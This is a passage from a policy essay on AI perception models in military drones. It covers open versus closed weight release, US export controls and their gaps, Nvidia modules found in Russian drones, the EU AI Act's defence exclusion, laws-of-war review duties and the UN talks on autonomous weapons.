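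A model with a trillion weights, stored at 4 bits each, takes up about 500 gigabytes. Computers from Nvidia's Jetson Orin family have been found in Russian drones, and the largest module in that family has 64 gigabytes of memory. The model would have to shrink about eightfold to fit.

GovAI forecasts that models as capable as today's best will take at least one to three years to fit on most drones, if hardware limits and efficiency gains continue as they have. In the trillion-weight example, that would mean halving the model's size every 4 to 12 months. The forecast covers only whether the models fit. GovAI finds that general-purpose models are still too slow for many drone tasks and haven't proved reliable in changing conditions, so useful autonomy could take longer. It advises the US military to keep training large numbers of pilots. Carnegie Endowment's *Confronting the Barriers to AI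 Diffusion in the U.S. Military* also says that drones still need a lot of help from pilots.

The same trade-off affects how much control a developer keeps. A developer can host a remote model, log its use and shut it off. For an onboard model, the developer has to hand over the weights, and the only remaining limits are those the drone maker builds in, such as The Fourth Law's geofence. Jamming therefore pushes militaries towards onboard models, which developers can control least. An enemy could also recover the weights from a crashed drone. GovAI suggests that fear of such theft may make American companies unwilling to let their models run in combat zones.

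GovAI warns that if those companies refuse, the American military may have to choose between weaker American models and Chinese open-weight ones. The warning is plausible because anyone can fine-tune the Chinese models on military data and install them on a drone. But it is a weaker argument for the companies to help, because more capable American drone models would give other countries a reason to speed up their own work, and those countries could capture or steal the models. GovAI acknowledges valid safety concerns about accelerating this work, and asks companies to weigh them against the danger of falling behind.

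Khlaaf and colleagues would probably object that GovAI's plan ties commercial AI more closely to weapons before anyone can guarantee that such models are secure. GovAI could reply that the Pentagon will use some model anyway, and that a Chinese one may have the worst hidden flaws. Both concerns are reasons to test any model thoroughly before it goes on a drone.

### The case for openness

Restrictions can hurt the defending side. CSIS found that Ukrainian engineers rely on open-source vision models. If the volunteers who trained detectors on footage from roadside cameras in 2022 had first needed a foreign company's approval, they might have lost much of the short period when those cameras were useful. Russia could use the same free models, but a large state can also train its own or steal other models.

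Unlike hosted models, open models can also run without an internet connection. A mine-clearance charity could fine-tune a free detector on pictures of local mines and run it on a laptop in the field. Conservation groups and small farms can use open models without sending their images to a company or worrying that it will raise its prices.

Outsiders can also examine an open model much more thoroughly than a closed one. Casper and colleagues point out that the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model, let independent researchers study the safety of a system close to the leading ones. Investigators can also compare a captured drone's software with public weights.

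Armed forces themselves depend on open-source software. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* notes that more than 96% of civil and military codebases contain it, and that American warships and missile-warning satellites run on systems derived from Linux. Militaries have therefore long accepted that their enemies can read some of the code they use. Most of this code is ordinary software rather than AI models, so the precedent doesn't prove that every model should be open.

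The best argument against open release is that developers can't take a published model back if it turns out to be good at something dangerous. Waiting six months still leaves them free to publish. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explores options between open and closed release, and recommends that developers who publish weights invest in safeguards that survive modification. It notes that these safeguards are still at an early stage.

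Open release is clearly better for small general detectors, because restricting access would inconvenience a great many harmless users to slow down a few who have other ways to get the technology. For the most capable general-purpose models, delaying release by several months could be justified if developers used the time to test for uses such as drone guidance.

There is a stronger case for withholding a detector already fine-tuned on labelled combat footage, even a small one. Its weights contain what it learned from data that is hard to replace, and few civilians need to tell T-72 tanks from T-90s.

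## What do export controls and AI laws cover?

Governments can forbid a developer to send a model abroad. In the United States, the main export rules for goods with both civilian and military uses are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs. These rules barely affect an object detector that anyone can download, and the EU's AI Act doesn't cover military use. As a result, most of the binding rules apply to the army that uses a model rather than the company that made it.

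### Why publishing a model frees it from control

The US Export Administration Regulations cover everything in the United States and all American-made items anywhere in the world, but they exclude published information and software, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. *§ 734.7 Published*, in the eCFR, the government's online text of the rule, defines unclassified software or technology as published once the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is enough, and the developer then needs no export licence, whoever downloads it. Sanctions are separate from these regulations, and Ultralytics screens some paying customers for them.

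Releasing weights only to approved applicants probably doesn't count as publishing them, so the regulations still apply. They don't apply if the developer gives the same weights to everyone, so the more cautious release involves more paperwork.

It is less clear whether a model counts as published if its licence forbids military use. OlmoEarth's models probably do, because their licence limits what people do with them, not who may have them. A model probably wouldn't count as published if its licence stopped users from passing it on.

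The exclusion has exceptions for some encryption software and for files that a machine can use directly to make a gun. The Commerce Department could in principle add another for targeting models, but it would have to define them. A detector for rocket launchers can have the same code and structure as one for fire engines, with different labels and weights.

Software made specifically for a weapon may instead fall under ITAR, the State Department's arms export rules. Those rules can stop an American company from selling a missile's guidance software abroad without permission, but they don't prevent a foreign company from downloading a civilian detector and adapting it for a weapon.

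### The 2020 rule on satellite images

BIS did once try to control a particular kind of computer vision software. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) required a licence to export it anywhere except Canada. The rule covered software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, the type of network used in YOLO, to analyse geospatial images and 3D maps made of points. The software had to do all of the following:

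1. Give the user a graphical interface for marking objects, such as vehicles or houses, and collecting examples of what the object is and isn't.
2. Reduce differences in scale, colour and rotation between the examples of the object.
3. Train the network on both sets of examples.
4. Find the object in new images by matching its rotational pattern with that of the examples.

Ordinary YOLO training doesn't fit the second or fourth item. The rule describes software that removes variation in colour and scale from the training images, whereas engineers usually add such variation at random so that the network learns to handle it. YOLO also has no separate step for matching rotational patterns. Someone fine-tuning it on the xView satellite images would therefore not have needed a licence, even if YOLO had been secret.

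The rule didn't list trained weights or labelled images. Berkeley Lab's *Issuance of Export Control Regulations*, a notice to the laboratory's staff, pointed out that the rule also left out the technology needed to develop the software. The rule describes the software so specifically that BIS may have had one product in mind.

The control was temporary because BIS had put the software in the 0Y521 series, a holding category in which controls last a year. They can be extended twice, by a year each time, while the United States seeks agreement from other countries. BIS took its proposal to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinate export controls. The group didn't formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic and had too little time for the proposal in 2021, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement*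 (2022). BIS used its second extension, which ran to 6 January 2023.

Extending the control again would have required a formal decision in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, a June 2026 copy of the control table, still includes the software but gives the 2023 expiry date and lists no amendment after January 2022. The control has therefore almost certainly lapsed. Unless BIS moved the software to another category, exporters can now send it to most countries without a licence.

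### The rule on closed weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It required licences to export advanced chips and, for the first time, the weights of AI models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted open weights. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open ones, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

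Training a detector takes far less computation than that threshold. Suppose it uses 500 billion operations per image and goes through 100,000 photographs 500 times. The total is 2.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, one four-millionth of the threshold, so the rule would not have covered the detector even if its maker had kept the weights secret.

In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. A year later, Congress's audit office, the GAO, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded it in November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The new rule removes the control category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final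 Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The replacement rule controls computing power instead. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if they know it will provide a large amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is the computing power of roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule could slow a Chinese company training a large general-purpose model, but an engineer can fine-tune a detector on a single chip.

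Commerce has also shown that it can control a model without a general rule. On 12 June 2026 it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including the company's own foreign employees, could access its Mythos and Fable models. Commerce was concerned about hacking, not targeting. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

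*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains why the legal basis is doubtful. BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 held that using software over the internet, without receiving its code, isn't an export. Congress is considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests BIS may not already have it. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued over the letter.

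Commerce withdrew the controls after about three weeks but kept the right to reimpose them, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. A similar letter could in theory stop a company from offering a hosted detector to foreign customers. Mayer Brown also suggests that BIS could use the holding category it applied to imagery software in 2020 to write a public rule for advanced models. Neither a letter nor a rule would cover published weights unless Commerce first changed the exclusion.

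### Nvidia's computers in Russian drones

A computer should be easier to control than a file, because someone has to ship it. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States has required a licence to send Russia almost any computer or advanced electronic part, and it normally refuses to grant one. iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV* notes that Nvidia has left the Russian market. But Nvidia's Jetson modules, small computers for robots and smart cameras, keep turning up in Russian drones.

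Faragasso's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* describes an Nvidia Jetson TX2 found in a Lancet-3 attack drone in 2023. Two years later, Ukrainian intelligence found a newer Jetson Orin in the V2U, a drone that reportedly chooses its own targets. Nvidia left Russia in 2022, the same year it began selling the Orin family, so that module is unlikely to have come from old stock.

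A robot maker can legally buy the Chinese Leetop minicomputer that held the Jetson Orin, and so can a trading company that plans to send it on to Russia. Hubina reported that Ukrainian intelligence had identified two Russian and two Chinese companies involved in supplying and assembling the V2U's components, but it isn't clear which of them handled the Jetson.

US controls can still apply after a resale, but an American fine is hard to collect from a trader in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can put the trader on its Entity List, which restricts sales of American goods to that trader. The trader can then buy through another company. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones, but suspended the change less than two months later during trade talks with China, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review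 and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The suspension now runs until 10 January 2027, under BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

Nvidia's withdrawal ended its own sales to Russia but not sales by resellers in other countries. Faragasso wants manufacturers to sell critical parts directly instead of through distributors, check who will use them, and stop sending some of them to China. Direct sales would make suspicious orders easier to notice. A ban on sales to China would also hurt the many Chinese companies and students who use Jetsons for ordinary robots, and would encourage them to buy Chinese alternatives.

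The small quantities also make smuggling easy. Serhii Beskrestnov estimated in 2025 that Russia launched 30 to 50 V2U drones a day, which would require 900 to 1,500 modules a month. Each module is about the size of a playing card, so a month's supply would fit in a few boxes. iHLS gives the price as $249. Even if smugglers tripled it, each drone would cost about $500 more. Some Russian systems already use a cheaper Raspberry Pi instead.

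The controls haven't kept the computers out of Russia's drones, but they may have raised its costs or delayed production. Wreckage contains only the modules that got through, and nobody has published a count of how many were stopped, so this evidence doesn't prove that the controls are useless.

### Europe's AI Act stops where military use begins

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI and regulates others according to risk. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems to the extent that they are sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies whether the user is an army or a private contractor.

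The word "exclusively" matters most for products with several kinds of customer. Recital 24, an explanatory passage that guides courts but isn't binding by itself, covers the main cases.

| Situation | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| A company sells a detector only for military use | No |
| An army adopts a detector sold for civilian use | Not to the army's use, even if it modifies the detector |
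| A company sells one product for both military and civilian use | Yes, but not to a customer's purely military use |
| A police force takes over a military system | Yes, and the police must make sure that it complies |

A civilian company therefore can't avoid the Act by also selling to an army. But if an army fine-tunes the company's traffic detector to find tanks, the Act doesn't regulate the fine-tuned model. Nor does it require the company to prevent this or the army to tell the company.

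The Act's exclusion for defence and national security is especially important for face recognition. The Act forbids companies to build face databases by collecting photographs indiscriminately from the web, which is how Clearview built its gallery. It also restricts live face recognition by police in public places. Neither rule would apply to a military intelligence unit doing the same things solely for defence. Police work isn't excluded in itself, so a government wanting to avoid the restrictions would have a reason to describe an operation as national security.

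As Garcia and Katirai point out, the same model can be illegal in one setting and unregulated by the Act in another. They call the exclusion a "legislative void" and give the example of emotion recognition, which they describe as banned for civilian use but allowed for armies. The civilian ban is narrower than they suggest, covering workplaces and schools.

The EU made the exclusion because its treaties leave national security to the member states and because, according to Recital 24, international law is a better way to regulate lethal force. Separate national laws or a treaty could still fill the gap. Even without the exclusion, the Act would have done little about the cases in Gaza, Ukraine and the United States, which are all outside the EU.

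### What binds the army

The laws of war apply whatever software an army uses. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. If they doubt whether a person is a civilian, they must treat that person as one. They must also call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Russia and Ukraine are parties to the protocol. The United States and Israel are not, although both accept that they must distinguish civilians from military targets.

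These rules don't set a minimum precision for a detector. Whether using one is lawful depends on how its detections are used. Analysts could lawfully use a detector with 15% precision to decide where to look if they then checked each vehicle properly. A drone that attacked every vehicle the same detector flagged would mostly hit civilians, and its commander could hardly claim to have verified the targets.

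Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States reviews its weapons under its own policy. Few countries are known to have a formal review procedure, and they rarely publish the results.

This system does not clearly cover perception models. Reviewers would examine an attack drone, but a government could argue that Maven Smart System is planning software and not a weapon. Software that helps decide whom to attack is better understood as part of a method of warfare. Otherwise, a state could review a missile without ever examining the software that helped select its target.

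Retraining as often as Ukraine does also complicates legal review. Fully reviewing each version could take longer than the version stays useful, but a review of only the first version would soon be out of date. A sensible compromise would be to approve a range of conditions and error rates, and repeat the review when a new version falls outside that range. This requires separate tests for different types of terrain and seasons.

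The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, addresses part of this problem. The January 2023 version requires a system to be tested again if its behaviour changes, for example through machine learning. Weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive allows weapons that choose their own targets, but most need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The deputy secretary of defence can waive this approval if there is an urgent military need.

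A weapon that attacks only targets selected by an operator counts as semi-autonomous and doesn't normally need senior approval. An American version of The Fourth Law's module would probably count as semi-autonomous, because the pilot picks the truck before the software takes over. An American V2U that searched for its own trucks would need the approval. Both weapons could run the same detector, so the directive regulates how the military uses a model, regardless of where the model came from.

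The directive is also a policy, not a law passed by Congress. The Pentagon can rewrite it, and someone injured because a target was misidentified can't sue under it.

### The UN talks and the advice for developers

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement in time for a review conference in November 2026. The drafts that the group worked on before its 2026 sessions placed duties on states but none directly on civilian developers. These duties included keeping human control over the use of force, limiting the kinds of target a weapon can attack and carrying out legal reviews.

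Governments in the talks have tried to avoid restricting civilian research. Under principles they adopted in 2019, any measures should not hamper "progress in or access to peaceful uses" of autonomous technology. This is reasonable for tools such as YOLO, whose users are overwhelmingly civilian. The same principles call for risk assessments when states design weapons, but this doesn't cover a developer who publishes a traffic detector.

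The group works by consensus, so one country can block a text. An agreement would bind only the states that joined it, and only if they chose to make it legally binding. A company would have to change its practices only if its own government passed rules that applied to it.

The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs and SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, have addressed civilian developers more directly, with EU-funded guidance and training on responsible innovation for AI practitioners and students. It encourages them to think about possible misuse or repurposing of their work while they can still change the design or release plan.

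This advice is voluntary and is most useful before release. A university team with a new aerial dataset could leave out a class for missile launchers, or share the images only with mine-clearance groups.
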